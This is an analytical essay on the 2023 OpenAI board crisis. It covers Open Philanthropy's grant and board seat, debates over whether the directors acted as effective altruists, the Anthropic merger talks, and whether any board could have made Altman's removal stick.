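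Another commenter replied that a blameless inquiry makes sense when the head of an organisation investigates the staff, because the head already has the authority to make them answer questions and to change their jobs afterwards. Nobody had that authority over Karnofsky and Christiano. The commenter also thought it silly to worry about scapegoating, because Open Philanthropy funded so much AI safety work that its critics could not have excluded its people if they had tried. The commenter who had raised the worry answered that if exclusion was both a bad idea and impossible, people should stop calling for it and ask for a public apology instead.

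This left the problem of accountability unsolved. Somebody still has to carry out a blameless post-mortem, and the people with the relevant information had no obligation to do so. Moskovitz has accepted some responsibility as a funder. In a later discussion of whether he could distance himself from unpopular projects by having intermediaries choose them, he wrote that in the world's eyes "We are ultimately responsible for the grants downstream of our decisions". That kind of responsibility doesn't require a funder to explain a particular decision to anyone.

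Some commenters wanted the leaders who had promoted cooperation with AI companies to retire, even if they had acted in good faith. The obvious objection was that this would discourage worthwhile gambles. One commenter added that a funder also gambles when it declines to act, but hardly anyone notices the opportunities it missed. If people punish only the visible failures, grantmakers will learn to make safe, modest grants. This commenter thought Open Philanthropy was already too cautious, and suggested separating grants that merely waste money from grants whose potential to do serious harm was clear in advance. People disagree about which kind the OpenAI grant was, which makes the dispute hard to resolve.

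Another suggestion was to judge leaders by how they had treated people who disagreed with them. If a decision goes wrong, the mistake is forgivable in a leader who had called the decision difficult and acknowledged the case against it, but a leader who had dismissed critics because he knew better should lose more trust. By this standard, Open Philanthropy did reasonably well in what it published in 2017, where it disclosed the conflicts, acknowledged past disagreements and said it expected new ones, but it did less well afterwards.

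One critic gave a small example. In 2022 somebody raised OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements with Karnofsky, who replied that he didn't know whether OpenAI used them and hadn't signed one. He had left the board by then, but he could have asked the people he knew there, including Toner. The public learned about the agreements two years later. One might have expected more curiosity from someone who had joined the board to improve OpenAI's governance.

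One commenter thought Christiano less to blame than Karnofsky, because he was only a technical adviser. Fowler's call to exclude those involved had no visible effect on Christiano's career. He has worked on AI safety for the US government, and in September 2026 he became a director of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation also put him on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the organisation.

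In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) seemed alert to the danger Hoffman had described. He wrote that joining was "not an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's safety practices", and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Open Philanthropy had been far warmer about OpenAI in 2017. The disclaimer may have little effect, since people will notice that a respected safety researcher has joined the board whether or not they read his reasons. But they can't fairly cite him as having vouched for the company.

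### The missing review

Open Philanthropy said it would review the grant informally every year and more deeply after three years, when it would consider renewing its support. It would ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did, and whether OpenAI was "a significant positive force" for reducing AI risk or was at least becoming one with Open Philanthropy's help.

An EA Forum user later searched Open Philanthropy's website and the forum for the results of the reviews and found nothing. Open Philanthropy reports no results on its page about the grant, though it may have done the reviews privately. If it did, the conclusions would be directly relevant to the disputes about what the board seat achieved.

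The user also found no later grants to OpenAI and guessed that Open Philanthropy had stopped believing in it. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI started taking investors' money in 2019, two years into the grant, and, as another user pointed out, no longer needed a charity's support. Open Philanthropy had planned the deeper review to decide whether to renew the grant, so it may have seen no reason to finish it once renewal was no longer in question.

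That would be understandable, but the questions were still useful after the funding ended, because Karnofsky stayed on the board, and the partnership continued, for more than a year after the three years were up. In a candid review in 2020, Open Philanthropy could have explained what he had managed to change, while he was still in a position to change more, and whether he still considered OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned" a year before Toner joined the board. Confidentiality would have limited what he could publish about the board's discussions, but Open Philanthropy could still have said whether it would make the same grant again.

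## Whether the directors and their decision count as effective altruist

Most people who blamed effective altruism in November 2023 did so because they thought effective altruists had fired Altman, not because of a grant from 2017. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023), published on the Tuesday, hours before OpenAI announced his return, said that people with "deep ties to effective altruism" held three of OpenAI's six board seats, meaning Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. It also said that Sutskever's views on AI were generally sympathetic to the movement. The article presented the affair as an example of EA's "strange detachment from practical expertise" and said the movement's followers did better on message boards than in boardrooms.

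Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes about AI, replied the next day in *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* (2023). He agreed that Toner and McCauley had deep ties to EA, but not that D'Angelo did. Semafor's evidence for D'Angelo was little more than his business links to Moskovitz and a claim that he had voiced similar worries about AI. None of the long-time effective altruists Lovely asked considered D'Angelo one of them. As for Sutskever, Lovely pointed out that Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking also worried about superintelligent machines.

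Lovely also challenged the claim about practical expertise, noting that Sutskever and D'Angelo had each co-founded a company worth billions and held a senior job there. Even if EA's insularity left the two effective altruists inexperienced, it wouldn't easily explain why two experienced directors made the same blunder. One of Semafor's examples was an early report that the directors had not thought they needed lawyers, but Toner later said that their lawyers were among the few people they told.

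Semafor and its critics argued about whether the directors were effective altruists, whether they fired Altman for effective altruist reasons, and whether the movement is accountable for what they did. These questions can have different answers. For example, a Quaker on a hospital's board might vote to fire its chief executive for reasons unrelated to being a Quaker, such as padded expenses.

### Who was an effective altruist

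The argument on the EA Forum over whether the directors were effective altruists began with the title of a thread. Fermi–Dirac Distribution, who had criticised the board's lack of foresight a few days earlier, started the thread to share the news of Altman's return. It is now called *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO “in principle”* (2023), but the title originally said that the EAs were out. One commenter asked people not to phrase things in ways "as tribal as this", since nobody knew what had happened. Another replied that the title was "literally accurate" because the two effective altruists on the board had gone.

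A commenter called Tristan explained the objection by saying that "EAs are out" sounded as if the movement wanted some of its own people on the inside, when it should want anyone who could resist commercial pressure. The defender of the title thought it a big stretch to get from "EAs are out" to "only EAs can be trusted with AI safety", and disagreed with the second claim anyway. They were mostly addressing different questions, since the defender argued that the phrase was true and Tristan objected to what it implied. Another commenter sensibly suggested writing that Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were out.

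Fermi–Dirac Distribution did change the title, but for a different reason. Larry Summers, one of the new directors, turned out to have said in 2017 that he liked EA, so it was no longer obvious that the EAs were off the board.

The title was accurate for Toner and McCauley. But Sutskever lost his seat in the same deal, and someone who read only the title would have thought the whole episode was a defeat for one faction. Whether that is right depends partly on who counts as an effective altruist. Possible tests are what people call themselves, who has employed or funded them, whether they help run the movement's organisations, and what they believe.

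Of the directors, McCauley most clearly meets the test of running EA organisations. Semafor reported that she sat on the board of Effective Ventures. A forum comment and an online database also link her to it, but they are weaker evidence. In 2023 William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who helped found the movement, named her as one of a small group of "senior figures" in it. She and Toner both sat on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

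Toner has the stronger record of employment at EA organisations. *Helen Toner on the OpenAI coup*, a Financial Times interview, reports that she had worked with Holden Karnofsky at GiveWell, a charity evaluator run on effective altruist principles, and that he invited her onto OpenAI's board. This supports the second-hand report. Semafor adds that she had worked at several other organisations linked to EA. The interview also mentions that she became a vegetarian out of concern for animals, which is common among effective altruists but also among other people.

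So OpenAI had weak grounds for telling a journalist in September 2023 that "none of our board members are effective altruists" and that their dealings with the movement were largely about AI safety. Lovely called this claim "bullshit". It might be defensible if being an effective altruist means adopting the label, but the denial came from OpenAI and doesn't show how the directors described themselves.

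Self-description is not very reliable either, because people close to an unpopular movement have reasons to avoid its name. Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, has said of effective altruism that she doesn't "identify with that terminology". Several people on Twitter found her answer bizarre.

Toner told the Financial Times that the firing "was about trust and accountability". She said the board at first thought the stakes were low and that it should be hands-off, but came to see itself as performing a critical function for the company and the world. This account describes her duties as a director and leaves open whether she would call herself an effective altruist.

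The results of these tests for D'Angelo largely match what Lovely said. Lovely searched the EA Forum and found Toner's name 87 times, McCauley's 24 times and D'Angelo's not at all. The count is a crude test, since it measures how often people discuss somebody, and Altman's name presumably appears often too. Scott Alexander wasn't sure how to count D'Angelo. In a passage reproduced by the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki, he wrote that D'Angelo "seems to have sided with the EAs in the recent fight". But if voting against Altman makes somebody an effective altruist, then effective altruists fired Altman by definition, and the claim that they did doesn't explain why the board fired him.

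Alexander quoted Summers as saying that he believed in effective altruism, but did not think he was worried about AI risk. Nobody in these discussions said that Summers had held a job or board seat at an EA organisation. If the only test is what people say about EA, the movement lost two directors and gained one, who might disagree with the others about everything that mattered at OpenAI. The label "effective altruist" covers people who care mainly about malaria as well as people who care mainly about AGI, so it is a poor guide to how a director would vote.

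Toner and McCauley were effective altruists in the ordinary sense of belonging to the network, whatever they called themselves. D'Angelo and Sutskever were not.

### Whether they fired Altman for effective altruist reasons

A Wall Street Journal headline that Gwern lists in a bibliography presented the firing as a sign of how much sway effective altruists had, and of their wish for slower progress in AI. If that is right, the directors removed Altman because they thought he was building AI too fast or too carelessly, and that the danger to humanity outweighed the company's success.

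Shear's statement that no specific disagreement about safety lay behind the firing is limited evidence against calling the decision effective altruist. Shear was not on the board when it voted, so he was presumably relying on what the directors had told him, and he was trying to calm a company in revolt. He also ruled out only a specific disagreement, and directors who worry about AI could lose faith in a chief executive without disagreeing with him about any particular product.

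The former directors' testimony about Altman's candour and resistance to oversight mostly agrees with Shear. McCauley testified that "smaller interactions gave me real doubt" about whether she could trust him, according to Courthouse News. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) report that Toner said she wasn't surprised to learn of ChatGPT from Twitter, because she was used to the board not being very informed. A director of a bank or a hospital could make the same complaints. Toner and McCauley had a reason to stress such ordinary motives, since they had seen people use EA to discredit them, but their accounts were consistent over several years.

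The composition of the majority is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on what Toner and McCauley say about themselves. Sutskever started the process, relying mostly on Murati's evidence, and it could not have succeeded without D'Angelo's vote. In his deposition, Sutskever said he had only "vague knowledge" that Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's largest funder. That makes it hard to see the firing as an effective altruist plot.

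The four were not a close circle either. During the crisis, Ben Pace, a writer on LessWrong, guessed that Toner and McCauley might have spent more than 50 hours together, but he would have bet at even odds that no other pair among the four had spent even ten. His guess fits Sutskever's testimony that he had little contact with the two women.

Mowshowitz went further in his 2025 commentary on the Wall Street Journal's reporting. He called the idea that the firing was about AI safety or EA "a false narrative" and said it was spread largely by Altman's allies and by people who hate anyone worried about AI. In his view, the directors fired Altman for ordinary CEO misconduct and would have been right to do so at any company.

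He is right about the main point but slightly overstates it. According to Courthouse News, Toner testified that OpenAI's original mission was "deeply related" to safety, and that safety had become less of a priority once the company had a for-profit arm. Two of the alleged deceptions concerned whether new models had passed, or needed to pass, a safety review. Any director should object to being misled about safety reviews, but one who thinks AGI could kill everyone will object more strongly. Fear of AI may therefore have made Toner and McCauley less willing to tolerate dishonesty, even if dishonesty was their reason for firing Altman.

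Such a concern for safety was also part of the job. When OpenAI announced Toner's appointment in 2021, Altman praised her understanding of AI and its "emphasis on safety", which he called "critical for our efforts and mission". OpenAI knew her views on safety and had recruited her partly for them.

The directors' beliefs about AI probably show more clearly in what they did after the vote. An ordinary board might fire a chief executive for lying, but few directors would tell the company's executives that its destruction could be consistent with its mission, as Toner did on the weekend after the firing. Murati's report that the directors didn't care if everyone quit, so long as Altman did not control AGI, is further evidence of this if it is accurate. The case for an effective altruist motive is therefore weak for the firing and somewhat stronger for the days when the board held out.

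### What the executives said about EA

The best evidence that EA mattered to anyone's motives before the firing concerns OpenAI's executives rather than the directors. The Wall Street Journal reported that in the Slack discussion two days before the board acted, the executives said the real problem with Toner was EA. A commenter in Fermi–Dirac Distribution's thread quoted one of their reasons, which was to avoid "being painted in the press as 'a bunch of effective altruists'".

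This worry was understandable so soon after Bankman-Fried's conviction. The executives may have objected only to how the company would look, not to Toner's beliefs. But the messages show that people at OpenAI were treating EA as a reason to remove a director before anyone outside the company blamed EA for the chief executive's removal. The commenter who relayed the messages was unsure whether this made it better or worse for effective altruists to use the phrase "EAs are out" themselves.

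Mowshowitz argues that false stories about effective altruists made Altman and his allies paranoid, and that this led Altman to mislead the board and try to force Toner out. One such story comes from the dinner that opens the Journal's article, where the investor Peter Thiel told Altman that effective altruists had taken over OpenAI, that half the company believed their ideas, and that "the safety people" would destroy it. Mowshowitz thinks what Thiel said was false but that Thiel probably believed it.

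That might explain the attempt to remove Toner, but it can't explain most of Sutskever's complaints, which were about how Altman treated his executives. Even that attempt has simpler explanations. Toner had criticised the company in print, and Altman told colleagues why this bothered him.

In the thread, a commenter, Robert, asked whether sexism had played a part, since both women had lost their seats. The comment drew a hostile response and fell to a score of −14 within minutes, though later votes brought it back to about zero. Someone replied with the more plausible guess that gender and EA both mattered little compared with whether a director was a "Yes-man to Sam" or was willing to disagree with him, although either might have made Altman less inclined to respect the directors who disagreed. D'Angelo, who was neither a woman nor an effective altruist, also voted against Altman but kept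 his seat. That is consistent with gender or EA having mattered, but also with the negotiations requiring someone from the old board to stay.

### The talks about merging with Anthropic

The merger talks with Anthropic are the evidence hardest to reconcile with the claim that EA had nothing to do with the crisis. In Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, traced Toner's personal ties through Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky to the Amodeis at Anthropic, then turned to the paper in which Toner had praised the company.

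Sutskever recalled a call on the Saturday, or possibly the Sunday, in which Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including both Amodeis, who were excited about the idea but raised practical difficulties. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about it. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. He said the discussions lasted "extremely briefly", and he believed the practical obstacles had ended them.

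Marketing AI Institute, a company that publishes AI news for marketers, reported that Sutskever had identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger. The transcript doesn't support this, because Sutskever said he did not know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. Toner disputed his account but accepted that the directors had discussed a merger.

The sequence of events makes it unlikely that the directors fired Altman in order to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, though a hostile reader could conclude that a former employee of an EA funder tried to hand the company to her old boss's family. The directors had chosen Murati to replace Altman, and they turned to a merger only after that plan began to fail. If a merger had been their aim, they would presumably have asked Dario Amodei before firing Altman. When the merger came to nothing, they appointed Shear,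 who had no part in Anthropic.

The talks with Anthropic show whom the directors trusted in an emergency. Personal ties probably helped, and so might the charter's promise to assist a safety-conscious rival close to AGI. Anthropic had not reached that point in November 2023, so the promise didn't apply. Still, a director who had read the charter could consider joining with a competitor without being influenced by effective altruism.

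### Whether the movement answers for them

Pace made the best case for judging Toner as an effective altruist. He argued that people should hold her to higher ethical standards than Altman because she owed much of her career to a movement that prided itself on openness and on trying to do the most good. If Altman had been deceptive and she had responded with deception of her own, Pace thought, she had not honoured a name that "used to mean something back when it gave her power". He considered it disingenuous to win a position through a movement that claimed unusually high standards and then behave like "a standard political player".

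Another commenter replied that Karnofsky's affiliation with EA was not the main reason he had joined OpenAI's board, and that Toner's seat had originally been his. If that is right, Toner did not get her seat through the movement's reputation, and she did not owe the movement much.

Pace answered by citing Karnofsky's own statements. In 2013 Karnofsky wrote that GiveWell was proud to be part of the "nascent 'effective altruist' movement". In 2015 he called GiveWell an effective altruist organisation, but added that people interpreted the term in different ways and not all of them applied. In 2016 he gave Open Philanthropy's connections in the EA community as a reason it was well placed to work on AI. Pace thought it accurate to say that "an EA organization got a board seat at OpenAI". He also reported, as evidence against his view, that most of the media articles he checked about GiveWell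 did not mention EA, so people who knew Open Philanthropy mainly through the press might not have made the connection.

This history shows what kind of organisation Open Philanthropy was, but not why OpenAI gave it a board seat. Pace guessed that the personal reputations of Karnofsky and Moskovitz mattered a good deal, along with the money, and that respect for EA was also "a relevant factor". Reputation and money would be enough to explain the seat, since OpenAI got $30 million from people its researchers already knew and lived with. Pace also assumed that Karnofsky had picked both Toner and McCauley. There is good evidence that he picked Toner, but Alexander, who followed these things closely, did not know how McCauley had got her seat.

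The charge of deception also depends on what Toner did, and Pace admitted that his comment might be factually false. The directors hid their plans from Altman until they had voted, but keeping a plan secret is not the same as lying about it. Pace's standard counts more strongly against the directors' conduct in the days after the vote. A movement that advertises openness should have expected its members to explain themselves, and the directors barely did.

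A more basic problem with holding EA answerable is that directors are supposed to use their own judgement on behalf of the organisation they serve. Taking instructions from the movement would have been a much worse breach of duty by Toner and McCauley than anything their critics alleged. The reported testimony traces the decision to Sutskever, not to instructions from an EA organisation. The movement helped put at least one of Toner and McCauley in a position to decide, so it bears some responsibility for the choice of person but not for the vote.

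In Fermi–Dirac Distribution's thread, a commenter called Ryan wrote that "we at least were the good guys", because a chief executive should not control the nonprofit board that oversees him. Another commenter objected that "we" made the directors into representatives of EA, when nobody knew how far their views matched the movement's and its members disagreed about the firing. Ryan replied that he had meant people concerned about AI safety more than effective altruists, and conceded that the directors had "overplayed their hand". The other commenter was willing to call them good guys "as concerned humans" but bad guys "as board members". The objection to "we" was also sound because people who claim the directors as their own when they look brave will find it hard to disown them if they later look foolish.

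Disowning the directors is easy to confuse with defending them. Mowshowitz says that EA was not the reason for the firing, but he still supports the people who did it. Lovely similarly thinks that blaming mainly EA is "a stretch", but insists that Toner's and McCauley's ties to it were real. To disown them, an effective altruist would have to say that they had never belonged to the movement or that their conduct had put them outside it. OpenAI's September statement comes closer to the first of these, but the company issued it before the crisis.

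Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to organisations linked to EA, told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes", and that the world should not rely on them working as intended. He was criticising the arrangement and said nothing against the directors. Calling it "EA-motivated" probably overstates EA's role, because OpenAI's founders had chosen a nonprofit before Open Philanthropy was involved.

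Lovely also thought the blame was ironic because critics had earlier faulted the movement for leaving Bankman-Fried in place. In April 2018, early employees of his trading firm, Alameda Research, some of them close to EA, tried to force him out for dishonesty and reckless risk-taking. They lacked the power to do it and resigned together. They also warned the Centre for Effective Altruism about him, but he stayed on the board of its US branch until 2019. At OpenAI, people with ties to EA did have the power to remove a chief executive they distrusted, and they used it. Both criticisms can be fair, since the earlier one is about ignoring a warning and the one about OpenAI is largely about acting on a warning badly.

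The commenter who defended the original title had a narrower kind of responsibility in mind. Toner and McCauley also sat on the boards of important EA organisations, and the commenter argued that their performance at OpenAI "surely has implications for their stewardship" of those. This argument doesn't depend on who is an effective altruist or why they fired Altman. Although Effective Ventures and the Centre for the Governance of AI were not responsible for OpenAI's board, they had to decide who should sit on their own.

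## Whether any board could have made the firing last

How much blame the directors deserve depends partly on whether any board could have kept Altman out. If a competent board would have succeeded, these directors wasted a strong position. Otherwise, the fault lies more with the people who designed OpenAI, including Altman, than with the directors who tried to use the power its bylaws gave them.

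The board clearly had the legal power to fire Altman. Karen Brenner of New York University's Stern School of Business told Fortune (2023) that it could "essentially take decisions unilaterally", without conferring with investors. But the directors could not make anyone work for OpenAI or supply it with computers, and the people who did the work and supplied the computers mostly wanted Altman back.

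### Power outside the boardroom

In the letter, employees threatened to join Altman at Microsoft unless the board resigned and he returned as chief executive. Over 500 had signed by Monday morning, according to Fortune (2023). The Pragmatic Engineer's *What is OpenAI* gives the total that night as 743 of 778, while another common count is 745 of 770, both more than 95% of the staff.

That figure probably exaggerates how strongly they felt. Some employees reportedly feared retaliation, and few people want to be among the last thirty who haven't signed. But OpenAI would have been crippled if even half the signatories had meant it, so this could not have reassured the directors much.

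The staff also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the firing put the sale in doubt. It went ahead after Altman returned. Gwern saw a flaw in OpenAI's design. The founders had kept the independent directors from holding equity, but OpenAI paid its staff in something very like it, and nobody had planned for a company so valuable that each employee might hold $10 million or more. The directors, who had nothing to gain from OpenAI's valuation, therefore needed the cooperation of people who had a great deal to gain from it. Many employees were also loyal to Altman, and the board had given them no reason to turn against him, so their financial stake doesn't show that they revolted out of greed.

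Microsoft had no board seat, but it had invested $13 billion, and Fortune's *In the battle to bring Altman back to OpenAI* (2023) judged that it had far more leverage than any other backer. Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain* attributes this leverage to Microsoft's perpetual licence to all of OpenAI's intellectual property short of AGI, including its source code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for money and computing power. Microsoft lacked only the people who knew how to use what it had licensed, and by Monday it was offering them jobs.

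The licence weakened any threat to let OpenAI collapse, because staff who moved to Microsoft could have carried on with the same code. Semafor reported that Microsoft's president had argued earlier that month that OpenAI's nonprofit status made it more trustworthy than Meta, so Microsoft seems to have been happy with the board's independence until the board fired Altman.

Altman also had powerful friends. Clark, Mascarenhas and Gardizy, in *If Sam Altman Returns to OpenAI, Board Will Go*, reported that by the Saturday major investors were pressing the board to reverse the firing. Newcomer's *Give OpenAI's Board Some Time* says that dozens of people visited Altman's house in San Francisco, and that the chief executives of Airbnb and Coinbase spoke up for him. The investor Ron Conway compared the firing to the Apple board's removal of Steve Jobs in 1985.

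Conway meant the comparison to Apple as a criticism, but Apple's board succeeded in removing a famous founder, and Jobs stayed away for more than a decade. Apple already had a chief executive, John Sculley, who wanted Jobs out and was prepared to say so, and no partner of Apple's was ready to hire its whole staff. OpenAI's board was trying to remove Altman without a willing successor.

### The seats lost in 2023

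The board was smaller in November than at the start of the year because Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had left. Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left to run for president, according to Axios' *What to know about OpenAI after CEO Sam Altman's bombshell firing* (2023). Commenters thought Zilis left because her ties to Musk were a conflict of interest, and Gwern believed that Altman had pushed Hoffman out.

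These departures made the firing possible. A board of nine would have needed five votes. Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* points out that only six directors remained, so four votes, from Sutskever and the three outside directors, were enough.

But the departures also removed people who might have handled Altman better. An EA Forum commenter thought it more likely than not that at least one of the three would have opposed his attempt to remove Toner. The commenter added that the more politically skilled among them might have found a compromise short of firing him. This is hard to check, but Zilis later testified that she had raised concerns about Altman, which gives it some support.

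Gwern says the six remaining directors were too evenly split to agree on replacements. A LessWrong user asked why the outside directors didn't just wait, since a vote to expel Toner would have ended in a tie. Gwern replied that Altman would never have forced a vote, because that would have meant admitting that the two sides were fighting, and that he would have looked for a quieter way to make her leave.

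Somebody else suggested that the directors could have negotiated over who would replace Toner. Gwern thought Altman would have refused to let her name her own successor, because he wanted the seat and her paper was only a pretext. That's plausible, but nobody has reported that the directors made such an offer. If they had made one and he had refused, they would at least have had something simple to tell the staff.

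One LessWrong commenter thought everybody had overlooked the mistake of losing board seats. By this account, people concerned about AI safety held about half the seats at the start of 2023 and none a year later. The commenter considered the seats among the most important assets these people had, and was surprised how little they had fought to keep them. But the commenter also wondered whether they were bound to fail anyway if Altman could always take the whole company elsewhere.

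The commenter was right that replacing departed directors deserved more attention. Appointing a director is routine while the board and chief executive get along, but it becomes a hostile act once they fall out. Gwern identified several points after 2018 when people worried about AI had a majority on the board or nearly did. Another commenter objected that some of them, including Sutskever, had become worried only later. Nobody in the movement could have stopped Hurd from leaving the board to run for president, but the outside directors could have pressed for replacements before the board became so evenly divided.

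More seats would have protected the directors against a takeover of the board, but would have done little against a staff walkout. The directors never lost a vote. Altman and Brockman were off the board by Friday night, so the other three still outnumbered Sutskever when he changed sides on Monday. They gave way because almost all of the company's employees were threatening to leave.

### What the directors could have done instead

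On the EA Forum, Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, wondered whether EA had just had "a pretty weak hand". Gwern agreed. Altman had co-founded OpenAI, designed its structure, voted for its directors, overseen its contracts with Microsoft and interviewed everyone it hired. In Gwern's view, the directors "only ever had the power that Altman gave them in the first place" and could not have done much. Altman's role explains why the directors started with so few allies, but other commenters still thought they had several better options.

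The board's easiest option was to publish its reasons at once. A LessWrong commenter noticed that public opinion shifted whenever a plausible account of the firing came out, and thought that confirming any of these accounts would have made a huge difference. Altman already knew he was out, so publishing the reasons could not have warned him. The board's silence also left Altman to explain the firing. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

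Mowshowitz warned that people given ten examples often judge the case by the weakest. The board also had no single alarming fact to offer. The WilmerHale summary, as reported in Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), attributed the firing to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Murati, who knew the evidence better than almost anyone, still wanted Altman back. So publishing the evidence would probably have divided the staff without winning most of them over. A divided staff might have been enough to make the firing last, since Microsoft's offer was so dangerous only because nearly everyone seemed ready to take it.

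Preparing Murati and Microsoft could have achieved more, but the board would have had to do it before the vote, when one leak could have ruined the plan. According to people familiar with the directors' thinking, they expected pressure from investors and the press but a different reaction from the executives, because several had complained to them about Altman. Asking Murati would have tested that assumption, but if she had told Altman, he could have tried to change Sutskever's mind before the vote.

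Fortune reported that Microsoft's executives learned of the firing one minute before the public. Nadella at first said that Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI without Altman, and the company didn't join the investors pushing for his return until the Saturday. So Microsoft might have accepted the firing if the staff had stayed. But the directors could hardly have trusted Microsoft with the secret, because it was Altman's most important business partner, and one of their complaints was that he had not told them about Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India. They could safely have phoned Nadella as soon as they had told Altman, but an hour's notice would hardly have won his support.

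The worst weakness in the case was that nobody had checked the stories in Sutskever's memo. An inquiry before the firing would have fixed that and given the staff a better reason to accept the result. But Altman would soon have learned of it from the interviews, and WilmerHale's later inquiry took about three months. In that time he could have pushed Toner out or won Sutskever back. The inquiry might also have concluded, as WilmerHale did, that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which would have made it very hard for the directors to fire him. That risk was a reason to hold the inquiry if the aim was to reach the right decision.

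The directors might have avoided most of these problems by putting Altman on leave while a law firm investigated. They could have done this without warning him or publicly accusing him of anything they weren't ready to explain. Shear promised an independent investigation when he took over, but by then the board had already announced its conclusion. The staff might have revolted over a suspension too, though a mass resignation would have been harder to organise while the investigation could still clear him.

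The four could presumably also have appointed new directors, even as they removed Altman. This might only have slowed a takeover, but a delay would have helped directors who thought they had to act immediately, and an experienced chair would have made the board harder to dismiss as amateurs. Recruiting was difficult because every approach to a candidate risked a leak to Altman, who was very well connected. After the crisis began, Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI reportedly turned down the chief executive's job before Shear took it.

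The board had already been waiting. Toner said that Altman could always come up with "some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation", according to Fortune (2024), and that it took years for all four directors to conclude that they couldn't believe him. A few more months would have let them check the memo and let the share sale close, which would have removed one immediate reason for employees to want Altman back. But they could have lost Toner's seat or Sutskever's vote in the meantime. The value of everybody's shares was also going to rise, and McCauley testified that the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

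The board would have had to act on some of the best suggestions years before the firing. A reply to Gwern suggested that the directors could have asked Altman early on for more power, taken advice from experts in corporate politics and prepared for a possible fight. They could also have encouraged employees to criticise OpenAI openly, so that the public would have known why Anthropic's founders had left.

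A comment on the LessWrong post *OpenAI leaks confirm the story* compared OpenAI's staff with trainee firefighters, who should prepare from the first day to enter a burning building. OpenAI's executives could have gone through the charter at every staff meeting to prepare employees for the fact that they might one day have to destroy the company. Toner's remark that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission would then have shocked them less. But this needed Altman's help, and he was most likely to give it while the directors still trusted him and saw no need to ask for it.

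### How open the outcome was

Outsiders kept changing their minds about who would win. The blog post *Yesterday OpenAI fired its CEO* reported within a day of the firing that traders on prediction markets thought Altman would probably not return within a year, and that Murati was the favourite to become permanent chief executive. Over the weekend, Manifold's traders put his chances of returning at 50%. Shontell (2023) wrote on Monday that the saga had seemed to be over at around three that morning, New York time, because the talks had failed. Polymarket's traders gave Altman a 10% chance on Monday and 55% on Tuesday, according to CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023).

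In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), Scott Alexander admired a market that had tracked the whole story, including the failed plan to reinstate Altman and the one that succeeded. Kalshi's *But can they predict which board members will survive the coming purge* claims that its traders had considered his return "a foregone conclusion". But Kalshi runs a prediction market and published this after the outcome was known, so it had an incentive to make its traders look prescient.

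The odds show that bettors were unsure, but not that the directors had a real chance. Somebody can bet at 50% because the two sides are evenly matched or because he can't see what is going on. People were also betting on whether Altman would return, which is not the same as whether the firing would work out for the board. On the Monday, his return looked unlikely because he seemed to be going to Microsoft, perhaps with most of the staff. If that had happened, the people who bet against his return would have won, but the board would have been left with an almost empty company.

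The people closest to the fight seem to have been unsure as well. Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Altman at one point texted Murati to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Sam this is very bad". She might have meant bad for OpenAI rather than for his chances, but he was evidently unsure enough to ask.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, thought the result showed that the board had never had real power. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," he told Guest and Meaker (2023) in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. According to DailyAI, he also said that the board had the power on paper, but that much of it really seemed to lie "with Altman personally, and the employees and Microsoft".

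Ord described that week's balance of power accurately. But another board might have won, because much of Altman's power came from the employees, who chose his side during a weekend when the directors told them almost nothing. Jaan Tallinn's remark about "fragility" is more careful, since a fragile arrangement can survive if people handle it well. Tallinn made the remark to Semafor before the two sides had agreed on Altman's return, and he also noted that traders on a prediction market now expected the affair to be bad for AI risk.

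Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that OpenAI could easily have moved on under a different chief executive if Altman had not threatened to destroy it. That is probably true, but any board that fired Altman had to plan for that threat, which he could make because his staff would follow him and Microsoft would hire them.

The directors' best chance was to persuade the staff to stay, because Microsoft and the investors could make leaving attractive but couldn't force anyone to go. If Murati had defended the decision and the board had explained it on the Friday, Altman's return would have been much less likely. Even then the board might well have lost, because a share sale was in doubt and the staff had jobs waiting at Microsoft.

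### Evidence that could settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from ordinary employees, since most of the public testimony is from directors and senior executives. If many of those who signed the letter said they would have stayed had they seen some of Sutskever's screenshots, or had Murati stood by the decision, then the directors could have made the firing last. If most of them have read everything published since and would still sign, better communication would not have saved the board. Hindsight would distort their answers, though, and those who gained from Altman's return have a reason to think they chose correctly.

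Records from the time would be more reliable. Microsoft's internal messages from the Friday and Saturday might show whether Nadella would have pushed for Altman's return even if the staff had not been leaving. Thrive's messages could show whether it was still willing to buy the employees' shares under a different CEO. If it was, the directors could have told the staff so on the first day.

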